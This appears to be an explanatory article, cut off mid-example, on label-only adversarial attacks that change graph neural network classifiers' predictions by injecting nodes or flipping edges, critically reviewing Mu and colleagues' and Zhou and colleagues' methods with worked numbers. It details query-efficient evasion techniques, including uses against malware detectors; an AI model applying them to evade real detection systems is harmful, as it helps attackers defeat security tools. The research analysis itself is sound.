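# Label-only attacks that change a graph classifier's prediction by adding nodes

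## Graph classifiers, injected nodes and what the attacker sees

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a whole graph as input and returns one class for it. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of the pairs, such as atoms connected by bonds, forum users connected by replies, or a program's functions connected by calls. Researchers have applied graph classifiers to tasks including drug screening, protein analysis and malware detection.

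Like image classifiers, graph classifiers can misclassify inputs that someone has deliberately altered. A node injection attack adds nodes to a graph. The attacker chooses the features and edges of the new nodes but leaves the original nodes, and the edges between them, unchanged. An attack is label-only, or "hard-label", if the attacker can submit graphs to the classifier but learns only the predicted class from each query. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) is still the only paper that directly addresses label-only node injection against graph classifiers. Most other work on injected nodes concerns a different task, the classification of single nodes inside one large graph.

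### From matrices to a class

Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The N-by-N adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Each row of the feature matrix X holds the numbers that describe one node, such as a code for the type of atom. Injecting k nodes adds k rows and k columns to A and k rows to X, but leaves the original N-by-N block of A unchanged. Kohli and Sikdar (2026) describe their injection attack this way in *PEANUT*. They allow no edges among the new nodes, which keeps the number of added edges down.

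A graph neural network (GNN) starts from the rows of X and updates each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Each update is called a round of message passing. After k rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within k steps of it. A pooling step, or readout, then combines all the node vectors into a single vector for the graph, usually their sum, mean or maximum. The last layers turn that vector into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label.

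The usual victim in label-only attacks on graph classifiers is the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* Its update rule is:

new vector of v = MLP( (1 + ε) × old vector of v + sum of the old vectors of v's neighbours )

Here MLP is a small feed-forward network, and ε is a number that the designer fixes or the model learns. GIN uses a sum because it discards less information than a mean or a maximum. A mean preserves only proportions, so one red and one green neighbour give the same result as two of each. A maximum preserves only which kinds of neighbour occur. Xu and colleagues proved that a message-passing network of this type can separate two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure for telling graphs apart, can also separate them. They also proved that GIN can match the test.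 GIN pools the node vectors before the first round and after every round, and uses all of these pooled vectors to make the final prediction.

### One added node, in numbers

An injected node affects the output by changing its neighbours' vectors and by adding its own vector to the pool. A simplified GIN, with ε set to 0 and no MLP, shows both effects on a ring of 20 nodes, each with a single feature equal to 1. After one round, every node holds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the attacker attaches a new node with feature 4 to one node of the ring before the round, that neighbour ends up with 3 + 4 = 7 and the new node with 4 + 1 = 5.

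| Pooling | Round 1, ring alone | Round 1, with new node | Round 2, ring alone | Round 2, with new node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 69 | 180 | 209 |
| Mean | 3 | 3.29 | 9 | 9.95 |
| Maximum | 3 | 7 | 9 | 18 |

Under sum pooling, the new node adds its whole vector to the pool. The increase after the first round is 9, of which 5 is the new node's own entry and 4 comes through its neighbour. After the second round the increase is 29, of which 12 is the new node's own entry and 17 comes through the ring, because the neighbour has by then passed the change on to both of its other neighbours. If the new node were attached to a hub with ten neighbours, the change would reach all ten in the second round. Even a node whose features are all zero, the default in Kohli and Sikdar's attack, has some effect here, because it receives a value from its neighbour in the first round and passes it back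 in the second.

Mean pooling gives each of the 21 nodes, including the new one, a weight of 1/21. The new node's weight shrinks as the graph grows. Discussion threads in the Reddit dataset that Xu and colleagues used have about 430 nodes on average, so one new account would have a weight of roughly 1/431. Under sum pooling, it would still add its full vector. Whether a shift changes the label depends on the learned layers after pooling and on how far the original graph was from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

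The victim's pooling method therefore matters a good deal to an attacker, and practice varies. Xu and colleagues used the sum for molecules and proteins and the mean for social networks, because each gave better accuracy on those graphs. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), whose edge-flipping method Zhou and colleagues adapted, used the sum throughout.

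The attack also depends on the node features. On the Reddit threads, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature, and networks that averaged over neighbours did no better than guessing. Injecting a node with that same feature would not change such a network's output, but this robustness is useless because the network cannot classify the threads. For their film-actor graphs, they instead used each node's number of neighbours as its feature. A new edge then also changes the features of the original node it touches, which gives the attacker a third way to influence the prediction. Zhou and colleagues removed this option by setting all the features in those graphs to 1.

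### Levels of access

A white-box attacker has full access, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as knowing the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. An attacker who has the model's weights can also use gradients to calculate, without trial and error, how much each possible edge would change the output.

At the next level down, the attacker sees internal embeddings, which are the node vectors inside the network before pooling. Kohli and Sikdar assume this access for their attack on graph-level tasks. They consider modular systems, where one component computes the node vectors and passes them to another. For a 20-node graph and vectors of length 64, a single query yields 1,280 numbers.

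At the next level the attacker sees a confidence value for each class. This is the score-based or "soft-label" setting, which Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) use in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*. They measure progress by the log of the highest score among the wrong classes minus the log of the correct class's score. The attack succeeds when this number rises above zero. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.93 and adding a node lowers it to 0.88, the measure rises from about −2.59 to −1.99, and the attacker knows that the node helped.

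When an added node leaves the label unchanged, a label-only attacker cannot tell whether the node helped the attack, hurt it or had no effect. With two classes, each label gives the attacker at most one bit of information. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the graph can flip them, so the attacker first has to find that boundary.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, ranked most of these settings by how much the attacker sees: white-box access first, then confidence values, then labels alone. Below those they put a setting in which the attacker may query some graphs but must alter others without any feedback, which they called the "restrict black box attack". Kohli and Sikdar use nearly the same phrase, "restricted black-box", for access to embeddings, which gives the attacker far more information. The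 plain term "black-box" is also ambiguous, since NIST's description of query access covers both labels and confidences, and the black-box attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) relies on prediction scores. Results reported under the same name may therefore rest on very different amounts of information.

Mu and colleagues point out that commercial services often charge by the query, and Wan and colleagues add that making many queries raises the risk of detection. Papers therefore report a query budget, the maximum number of times the attacker may ask for a prediction on one target. A separate perturbation budget limits how much of the graph the attacker may change, and papers define it differently.

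### When the attack happens, and what counts as success

An evasion attack changes only the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack interferes with training, for example by inserting or altering training samples. The distinction is clearer for graph classifiers than for node classifiers. A node classifier often trains and predicts on the same large graph, whereas a graph classifier receives each test graph separately, so adding nodes to one molecule or thread doesn't change the model or its predictions for other graphs. Zhou and colleagues, Mu and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues all study evasion.

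An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the class the attacker chose. To adapt their measure to targeted attacks, Wan and colleagues replace the highest score among the wrong classes with the score of the chosen class. With two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong class.

Three datasets recur in the label-only work. COIL-DEL contains graphs made from images of 100 objects. Each node is a point in the image with its coordinates as features, and the class is the object. Each graph in IMDB-BINARY contains an actor and their co-stars, with an edge between any two people who appeared in the same film, and the class is a film genre. Each graph in NCI1 is a chemical compound whose nodes are atoms of 37 types, and the class records whether the compound held back the growth of human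 tumour cells in a laboratory screen. All three belong to TUDataset, a collection of more than 120 graph datasets that Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020) describe in *TUDataset*. The collection remains a standard benchmark, and *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) uses it to test a new method.

| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Average nodes | Average edges | GIN test accuracy | Test graphs left to attack |
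|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 3,900 | 100 | 21.54 | 54.24 | 77.95% | 304 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 2 | 19.77 | 96.53 | 77.00% | 77 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 2 | 29.87 | 32.30 | 77.37% | 318 |

The figures come from Mu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues swap the node and edge averages of COIL-DEL and IMDB-BINARY, and Xu and colleagues' average of 19.8 nodes for IMDB-BINARY confirms the error. The last column matters for reading results because the success rate is the share of originally correctly classified graphs whose prediction the attack changes, which excludes graphs that GIN already gets wrong. On IMDB-BINARY that leaves 77 graphs, so a single graph moves the success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

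### Whether an attacker can add a node, and whether the true label survives

The alternative to injection is structure perturbation, which *JANUS* (2025) defines as modifying existing edges or features while keeping the set of nodes fixed. Zhou and colleagues consider this unrealistic for social networks, since an attacker cannot change the connections between other people's accounts. Opening a new account is easier. In the Reddit graphs, an edge means that one user responded to another, so an attacker can add a node and an edge without anyone's cooperation by using a new account to reply to a comment. Similarly, a malware writer can add functions and calls to them as long as the program still works.

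Mu and colleagues disagree, holding that an attacker can influence the interactions between accounts. They also raise two objections to fake nodes. The first is that the effect depends heavily on where the nodes attach, and a node at the edge of the graph needs more links, which makes it easier to detect. The second is that injection can't delete anything. That objection has some force in dense graphs, since their attack removed more edges than it added on IMDB-BINARY. But it doesn't answer Zhou and colleagues' complaint, because an outsider usually can't delete a link between two strangers.

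A changed prediction is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Dai and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an attack through an "equivalency indicator", which must confirm that the original and altered graphs mean the same thing for the task. One version of the indicator consults a gold-standard classifier, and the other requires the change to be small and local. The gold-standard classifier is unnecessary for threads and programs, because a thread stays in the subreddit where it was posted whoever joins in, and malware remains malware when a few unused functions are added.

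Adding an atom to a molecule makes a different compound, which may act differently on tumour cells. If the new bond breaks the rules of valence, the graph describes no stable molecule and has no true label. For NCI1, the best way to check the label would be to screen the altered compound in a laboratory. The small size of a change is weak evidence that the label still holds, because one atom can decide whether a drug works. IMDB-BINARY raises a similar problem, though with less at stake, when an injected node represents an actor who never existed, linked to films that nobody made.

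There is evidence that edits within a small budget can change the true label. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated synthetic graphs from a known random process, so they could compute the most likely class before and after each edit. For most nodes, the usual edge budgets allowed a large fraction of graphs in which the true class had changed. All the GNNs they tested also often kept their old answer after such a change, a fault they call over-robustness. Their experiments concern single nodes, many of which have so few neighbours that a handful of edits replaces the whole neighbourhood. A budget of a tenth of the nodes does not replace a whole graph, so the result may carry over only in part. Nobody has run the corresponding test for injected nodes and whole graphs.

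The survey *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) cites an analysis of 54 common graph datasets that found identical graphs with different labels, so structure alone does not determine the class of those graphs. Mu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both count an attack as successful whenever the prediction differs from the original label, so their figures for NCI1 may include altered compounds for which the new prediction is correct.

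## The label-only attack that flips edges (Mu and colleagues, 2021)

Zhou and colleagues' node injection attack reuses an optimisation that Mu and colleagues designed for changing edges. In the original attack, the nodes stay fixed and the attacker may "flip" any pair of them, adding an edge if the pair has none and deleting it if it has one. The attacker looks for the smallest set of flips that changes the label.

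A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, so there are 2^435 possible sets of flips, far too many to try. Away from the decision boundary, the labels also don't show which flips would bring the graph closer to it. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem for images. A classifier's label is a step function of its input, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The paper's OPT attack therefore searches over directions instead of images. For any direction, an attacker can use labels to measure how far the image must move before its class changes, and an optimiser can then try to reduce that distance. Mu and colleagues applied this idea to graphs.

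### Distance along a direction

A pair of nodes is either flipped or not, so a graph has no obvious equivalent of a direction. Mu and colleagues create one by giving every pair a weight between 0 and 1. The attack flips only the pairs with a weight of 0.5 or more. Mu and colleagues describe each weight as the probability that its pair flips, but the threshold makes the result deterministic.

Let Θ be the vector of all the weights. The attacker scales it to length 1 and multiplies it by a growing number λ. At λ = 0 every weight is 0 and the graph is unchanged. As λ grows, the pairs reach 0.5 one after another, the heaviest first, and each flips as it gets there. A direction is therefore a ranking of the pairs, together with the spacing between them. The distance g is the value of λ at which the label first changes:

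g(Θ) = smallest λ > 0 for which f( h(A, λΘ/‖Θ‖) ) ≠ y₀

In this formula A is the adjacency matrix, h carries out the flips, f returns the classifier's label and y₀ is the original label.

To measure g, the attacker runs a binary search between the original graph and a differently labeled graph along the direction. At each step, the attacker queries the midpoint of the interval. If the label there differs from the original's, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. The search continues in that half and stops when the interval is shorter than a set tolerance.

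This search is certain to find the nearest boundary only if the label switches once along the line. Suppose eight pairs flip in turn, and the label changes at the third flip, reverts at the fourth and changes again at the seventh. A binary search over the number of flips tests four first, gets the original label and rules out anything lower. It then tests six and seven and returns seven, although three flips would have been enough. A GNN's label can revert like this because one flip can offset another's effect on the pooled vector.

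Cheng and colleagues guarded against this in the 2018 attack. When they measured a distance from scratch, they stepped outward in small increments until the label first changed, then ran the binary search only within the last increment. Mu and colleagues describe the binary search without the outward scan. On a graph, querying after every flip would be certain to find the first change, because nothing changes between flips. For a 30-node graph at the largest budget they tested, that would take up to 87 queries, while a binary search over the same flips takes about seven. Mu and colleagues do not report how often labels switch back, so it is unclear how much accuracy the binary search loses.

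### The objective p

Minimising g alone does not minimise the number of flips, because a direction can reach the boundary after a short distance and still push many pairs over the threshold. Mu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, p, which is meant to count the flips needed at the boundary. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a sum of how far each weight exceeds 0.5:

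p(Θ) = sum over all pairs of clip( g(Θ) × normalised weight − 0.5 )

The clip function turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Mu and colleagues replace an L0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries of a vector, with an L1 norm, which adds up the entries' absolute values.

They motivate p with an example of two directions in a graph with only two pairs. Both directions reach the boundary at the same distance, √2/2 or about 0.71. At that point the first direction has weights of √6/4 and √2/4, about 0.61 and 0.35, so it flips one pair. The second has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so it flips both. The attacker should prefer the first direction, but p ranks them the other way round:

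| Direction | Weights at the boundary | Pairs flipped | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61, 0.35 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.50, 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

The example also puts the boundary along the first direction at a distance of 0.71, which is impossible. The label can change only when a pair flips, and along this direction one pair flips at λ = 0.58 and the other at λ = 1. If the first flip changes the label, then g is 0.58, the heavier weight there is exactly 0.5, p is 0, and the two directions tie.

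The same reasoning gives a general formula. If the label changes when the k-th heaviest pair flips, that pair's weight at the boundary is exactly 0.5. Writing w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights in descending order, and ignoring the upper limit of the clip, we get:

p = 0.5 × [ (w₁/wₖ − 1) + (w₂/wₖ − 1) + … + (wₖ₋₁/wₖ − 1) ]

The flip that changes the label always adds zero to p, and so does any other pair with the same weight. A direction that flips 50 pairs with equal weights therefore has p = 0, the lowest possible value, just like a direction that flips one pair. So p measures how unevenly the weights of the flipped pairs are spread.

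In practice, p and the number of flips are probably correlated to some extent. When the weights are scattered, each further flip before the boundary increases p, so directions with a low p tend to need fewer flips. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed problem may have a different optimum from the original, and they rely on their experiments to show that the relaxation works anyway.

### Finding a starting point

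The optimisation needs a starting direction along which the label changes. Mu and colleagues first look for one in small parts of the graph. They use the Louvain community-detection algorithm to divide the nodes into clusters with many edges inside and few between. Within a cluster, the attacker draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, flips that fraction of the cluster's node pairs, chosen at random, and queries the label. The attacker repeats this 5n times for a cluster of n nodes and, of the sets of flips that change the label, keeps the smallest. If no cluster produces one, the attacker tries the pairs that link one cluster to another, and finally the whole graph.

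Mu and colleagues search one kind of component at a time. They argue that flips within a component push the graph in the same direction, while flips in different components interfere with each other. They search clusters first because clusters have fewer possible sets of flips than the links between them, and the whole graph last because it has by far the most. They also prove that dividing the graph into κ clusters shrinks the search space by a factor of about 2 to the power κ⁴. This factor applies to an exhaustive search, which no attacker runs. Mu and colleagues note that the measured gain is much smaller because they cap the number of queries.

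In an ablation against GIN, Mu and colleagues compare the full sequence with a random search of the whole graph. The figures appear to cover only the initial search, since the complete attack uses several times as many queries.

| Dataset | Clusters first: success | Flips | Queries | Whole graph only: success | Flips | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 89% | 8.88 | 175 | 84% | 14.46 | 339 |
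| IMDB-BINARY | 79% | 17.27 | 293 | 57% | 17.62 | 308 |
| NCI1 | 88% | 12.57 | 437 | 59% | 43.09 | 463 |

Searching the clusters first raises the success rate on all three datasets, by 22 points on IMDB-BINARY and 29 on NCI1. It saves many queries only on COIL-DEL. In a third version, the attacker searched the links between clusters first. This did slightly better on IMDB-BINARY, where most successful starting points lay among those links. Mu and colleagues suggest that the dense graphs in IMDB-BINARY are hard to divide into clusters.

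The gain may come more from drawing smaller sets of flips than from using communities. Drawing a random fraction of the 435 node pairs in a 30-node graph gives about 218 flips on average. A cluster of six nodes has only 15 pairs, so the average draw there is seven or eight flips. The cluster search therefore tries small sets far more often, and the attacker wants a small set that succeeds. The ablation does not include a search that draws equally small sets from the whole graph, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

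### One query per direction

To reduce p, the attacker has to know how small changes in Θ affect it. Measuring p by binary search in each of 100 nearby directions would take hundreds of queries for a single step. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, found a method for images that needs fewer queries. An optimiser can make progress knowing only whether a nearby direction is better or worse, and a single label is enough to determine this. The attacker moves along the new direction by the old distance g and queries the classifier there. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in the new direction than in the old one; otherwise, it is further away. In their experiments, this method used five to ten times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

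Mu and colleagues compare the two directions at equal p instead of equal distance. The attacker calculates the multiplier g* at which the new direction would have the same p as the old one. This takes no queries because it is arithmetic on known weights. The attacker then queries the graph at g*. If the label changes, the new direction reaches the boundary at a lower p, so the sign of the change in p is −1. Otherwise, the sign is +1.

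Suppose, for example, that the label changes only when two particular pairs have both flipped, and the current direction gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The second pair flips at λ = 0.83, when the first has a weight of 0.67, so p is 0.17. A nearby direction has weights of 0.724 and 0.690. It would have the same p at g* = 0.825, where the two weights are 0.60 and 0.57. Both pairs have flipped there, so the query returns a changed label and the sign is −1. This is correct, since p in the new direction is 0.025. But the attacker still has to flip two pairs, and p fell only because their weights are more equal.

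The test needs g* to be unique, and Mu and colleagues prove that it is, except when p is zero. They rule out that case by arguing that p = 0 means no flips, and that a graph with no flips cannot have a new label. But under their own rule, a weight of exactly 0.5 flips its pair and adds nothing to p. If the initial search gives every selected pair the same weight, all of them reach 0.5 together, and the starting direction has p = 0 however many flips it makes. Every multiplier below the boundary also gives p = 0, so g* is undefined. A binary search usually stops slightly past the boundary, which makes p slightly positive and g* computable, but the first steps then depend on the search tolerance. The test also relies on the assumption that labels switch only once along a line, because the attacker cannot tell from a single label which of several boundaries it has crossed.

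One sign gives little information about which way to move in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the attacker averages many. At each step, Mu and colleagues draw Q = 100 random directions. For each direction, they add 0.1 times that direction to Θ and use one query to find the sign. They then average the results and move Θ the opposite way. The method is a form of signSGD, or sign stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes 100 queries plus a binary search to measure g again. After the initial search, the attack uses about 1,400 to 1,500 queries on each graph, enough for roughly 14 steps.

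Their formula differs from Sign-OPT's only in how it treats each random direction. Sign-OPT multiplies the whole direction by +1 or −1, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries. Mu and colleagues take the sign of every entry, which turns each one into +1 or −1 and discards the sizes. Cheng and colleagues tried both versions on images in 2019 and found that taking the sign of every entry was slower. Mu and colleagues did not run the comparison, so it is unknown whether the same holds for graphs.

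Mu and colleagues measured what the one-query test saves by running the attack with a full binary search in its place. The success rates of the two versions were within a percentage point of each other.

| Dataset | Queries with the test | Queries without | Flips with the test | Flips without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 1,622 | 9,859 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,800 | 12,943 | 16.19 | 16.05 |
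| NCI1 | 1,822 | 10,305 | 7.16 | 7.60 |

The test has the clearest experimental support of any part of the attack. On IMDB-BINARY, it cut the number of queries to 14% of what it had been. This reduction fits the mechanism, since it implies that each binary search took about seven or eight queries.

### The convergence theorem

Mu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected size of the gradient of p during the attack. If the gradient is close to zero, the attacker has reached a point where small changes to Θ no longer help. With d pairs of nodes, T steps, Q random directions per step and a smoothness constant L, the bound is of the order of:

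√d · L / √T + √d · √(Q + d) / √Q

The first term shrinks as the attacker takes more steps, but the second remains however long the attack runs because it does not contain T. Sign-OPT's bound has a similar term, d/√Q, which only more queries per step can reduce.

For a 30-node graph with Q = 100, the second term is about 48 before any constants. The last line of the proof seems to contain a slip, because the line before it divides by Q rather than √Q. Correcting this reduces the term to 4.8. Either way, the bound is too loose to be informative, because it is weaker than the proof's own assumption that the gradient never exceeds σ. Even with the slip corrected, the second term alone is at least 27σ for this graph once the proof's constants are included.

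To check the assumption, Mu and colleagues measured gradients on five IMDB-BINARY graphs with 13 to 60 nodes. The norms all stayed near 0.1. This is evidence that the norms are bounded, at least on those graphs, but a bound of 2.7 or more adds no information when the measured value is 0.1. The steady norms also don't indicate convergence, because that would require them to fall towards zero.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient of p changes smoothly, which fails in simple cases. If the label changes only when two given pairs have both flipped, p equals 0.5 × (larger weight / smaller weight − 1). This function has a sharp corner at its minimum, where the weights are equal. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that, for images, the distance to the boundary usually varies continuously with direction. The 0.5 threshold makes that argument much weaker for graphs. The support for the attack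 therefore comes from its measured results.

### What a budget of 0.2 allows

Mu and colleagues set the perturbation budget to 0.2 by default. They describe it as the fraction of a graph's edges that the attacker may change, but their formula divides the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix by N(N − 1). This makes the budget a share of all pairs of nodes, whether or not an edge connects them. The algorithm uses the same formula to check whether an attack has succeeded.

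The difference is large in sparse graphs. A 30-node graph has 435 pairs, so a budget of 0.2 allows 87 flips. The average NCI1 compound has 32 edges, so an attacker could delete every edge and still have more than 50 flips left.

| Dataset | Average edges | Flips allowed by the formula | Flips if the budget were a share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 54.24 | 44 | 11 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 96.53 | 37 | 19 |
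| NCI1 | 32.30 | 86 | 6 |

These limits are for a graph of average size in each dataset. The results fit the formula better than the prose description, since successful attacks on NCI1 changed an average of 7.16 edges, more than a fifth of the edges in an average compound. Smaller budgets also allow more changes than they seem to. With a budget of 0.05, the attack still succeeded on at least 40% of graphs in each dataset, and the limit for a 30-node graph is 21 flips, equal to about two thirds of the number of edges in an average NCI1 compound.

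### Results against GIN

The experiments date from 2021 and concern three architectures from 2018 and 2019, so they are a historical baseline and not a measure of how vulnerable current graph classifiers are. Besides GIN, Mu and colleagues attacked two networks with learned pooling, SAG and Graph U-Nets, but only on IMDB-BINARY and NCI1, because neither network classified even half of the COIL-DEL test graphs correctly. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. At a budget of 0.2 the attack on GIN did as follows:

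| Dataset | Success rate | Edges changed, successful attacks | Queries, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 92% | 4.33 | 1,622 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 82% | 16.19 | 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 89% | 7.16 | 1,822 |

On COIL-DEL, the average successful attack changed about 2% of node pairs, a number equal to 8% of the edges in an average graph. The attack used more than 1,600 queries per graph, counting the graphs on which it failed.

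Most of the success comes from the initial search, which alone had success rates of 89%, 79% and 88% on the three datasets. The optimisation that follows mainly reduces the number of flips. It cut the average from 8.88 to 4.33 on COIL-DEL and from 12.57 to 7.16 on NCI1, but on IMDB-BINARY about 1,500 further queries removed only one flip out of 17. The averages cover slightly different sets of graphs because the success rates differ, but the contrast between the datasets is too large for that to explain. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries would lose little by stopping after the initial search, unless the size of the change matters.

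The NCI1 figure is less certain than the others. In a separate count of additions and deletions at the same budget, Mu and colleagues report an average of 12.84 added and 1.12 removed edges on NCI1. The total, 13.96, is nearly twice the 7.16 they report elsewhere. The two totals for IMDB-BINARY are 20.49 and 16.19, while those for COIL-DEL agree. Mu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One of the two baselines was RL-S2V, a reinforcement learning attack that Dai and colleagues introduced. It makes a fixed number of edge changes, choosing first one end of each edge and then the other. At the end it receives a reward of +1 if the label has changed and −1 if it has not, although a variant uses confidence values. Mu and colleagues gave RL-S2V the same number of flips as their own attack and a similar number of queries. At a budget of 0.15 on IMDB-BINARY, it succeeded on fewer than 40%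 of the graphs, compared with 72% for theirs. It also took about two hours per graph on that dataset, while theirs took under two minutes.

Comparing the two methods at equal queries per graph ignores the main purpose of RL-S2V. Dai and colleagues trained a single policy over many graphs so that it could attack new ones without querying the classifier. The success rates that Mu and colleagues report on NCI1 are also inconsistent. Their introduction gives about 92% at a budget of 10%, against about 75% for RL-S2V, but their detailed results give 89% at a budget of 20%. A larger budget cannot lower the success rate, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

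The other baseline changed edges at random. For each graph, the attacker picked a random perturbation rate, made as many queries as the main attack and kept the smallest successful change. On COIL-DEL, it succeeded on only 9.25% of the graphs at a budget of 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation of the initial search, where a random search of the whole graph reached 84% on the same dataset with a fifth of the queries. The baseline may have drawn its rate only once per graph. If the rate can be anything from 0 to 1, four draws in five exceed the budget, and the success rate cannot go much above 20%. The 84% is the better guide to what random flipping can do. Compared with that figure, the full attack's lead in success rate is much smaller, though it still needs far fewer flips.

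Mu and colleagues also tested two defences, and neither reliably stopped the attack.

### Later label-only work

Few researchers have studied label-only attacks on graph classifiers since. In 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Breaking Free from Label Limitations*, still described work on attacking graph classification as relatively scarce. They list Mu and colleagues' method among attacks that depend on labels but leave it out of their experiments. Their own attack never queries the victim model. It trains a substitute network without labels and flips the edges that most change the substitute's representation of the graph.

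Their budgets were one, two or three edges per graph, far smaller than 87 flips. Three flips chosen by their method lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy on NCI1 from 73.97% to 68.13%, while three random flips lowered it only to 72.51%. Mu and colleagues attacked a different model and used a different measure, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Still, an attack that succeeds on nearly nine graphs in ten with a budget of 0.2 might succeed far less often with a budget of three edges.

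Other attacks differ in what the attacker can see or is trying to achieve. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also uses queries to optimise edge flips, mainly against node classifiers, but it needs the model's output scores, which the paper acknowledges is a stronger assumption than labels alone. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) works without output probabilities and adds never-executed calls to a program's call graph. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also uses only labels, but its aim is to infer whether a given graph was in the training data. The attacker queries perturbed copies of the graph, and the inference generally becomes more accurate with more copies, though even one to ten give some information.

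Research on images has since moved away from the method that Mu and colleagues adapted. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) places OPT and Sign-OPT in earlier work and describes discrete search strategies as the state of the art that followed. Discrete search seems well suited to graphs, because edge flips are already discrete and relaxing them to continuous weights causes the problem with p.

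## Restricting the search to injected nodes (Zhou and colleagues, 2022–2023)

*Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* began as a course project at UCLA. Zhou and colleagues dated it June 2022 and posted it online in November 2023. Their attacker knows nothing about the classifier's architecture, gradients or output scores, and counts any wrong label as a success. They reused Mu and colleagues' optimisation method for edge flips but changed which pairs of nodes it may alter.

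### The smaller search space

In the edge-flipping attack, every pair of nodes has a weight, and the attacker flips the pairs whose weight reaches 0.5. Zhou and colleagues add k new nodes to a graph of N nodes and give weights only to pairs made up of one new node and one original node. The weights therefore form a k-by-N matrix instead of an N-by-N one.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) gives a general form for the adjacency matrix after an injection, in four blocks:

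A′ = [ A, B ; Bᵀ, O ]

Here A holds the edges among the old nodes, B the edges between old and new nodes, and O the edges among the new nodes. Zhou and colleagues search only over B, so the attacker cannot use edges between new nodes, which the general form allows.

The perturbation budget in this attack is the number of new nodes as a share of the original ones, and Zhou and colleagues report results for 10% and 15%. In a 30-node graph, 10% is three new nodes with 90 possible links, whereas the edge-flipping attack has 435 pairs to choose from. There are still 2^90 possible sets of links, far too many to try, but each optimisation step adjusts 90 weights instead of 435. With Mu and colleagues' setting of 100 random directions per step, the number of queries stays the same, so each step should be less noisy.

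Nearly every flip now adds an edge, because an injected node starts with few links or none. A flip deletes an edge only if the attacker created that edge when first attaching the node.

The restriction also removes much of what made the original attack's initial search effective. Mu and colleagues looked for a starting point inside communities of nodes, where a random draw flips only a few pairs. An injection attack cannot change the pairs inside a community of old nodes, only the links from new nodes to that community.

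### Features and attachment

A new node needs features before the attacker can submit the graph. Zhou and colleagues fix the features before the search begins and use queries only to choose links. In IMDB-BINARY, every node has the feature 1, so there is nothing to choose. In NCI1 the attacker must pick a type of atom, and in COIL-DEL a pair of coordinates. If a new node's features push the classifier towards the original class, the search can only compensate by changing the node's links. Other attacks use queries to choose both features and links.

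Zhou and colleagues attach each new node either to a random existing node or to the existing node with the most neighbours. The second option should spread the change further, and it requires no queries because the attacker can count neighbours without the classifier.

Attaching the nodes may be enough to change the label. In that case the attack has succeeded before the search over links begins.

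### One new node in a four-node graph

In a small example, the old nodes are a, b, c and d. Nodes b, c and d form a triangle, and a is connected only to b, so a has one neighbour, b has three, and c and d have two each. The classifier is the simplified GIN from the first section, with all features equal to 1, two rounds of message passing and sum pooling after the second round. The pooled sum is then the total of (number of neighbours + 1)² over all nodes, which is 4 + 16 + 9 + 9 = 38 for the original graph. The classifier returns class 0 for sums below 62 and class 1 otherwise, and the attacker sees only the class.

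| Links of the new node x | Pooled sum | Class |
|---|---|---|
| a | 47 | 0 |
| b | 51 | 0 |
| a, c | 59 | 0 |
| a, b | 61 | 0 |
| b, c | 63 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 75 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 91 | 1 |

The attacker attaches x to b, the node with the most neighbours. The class is still 0, so the search begins. The weight matrix has one row for x and four columns for a, b, c and d. Suppose the first random draw that changes the label flips the pairs of x with a, c and d, so that x is now linked to all four old nodes.

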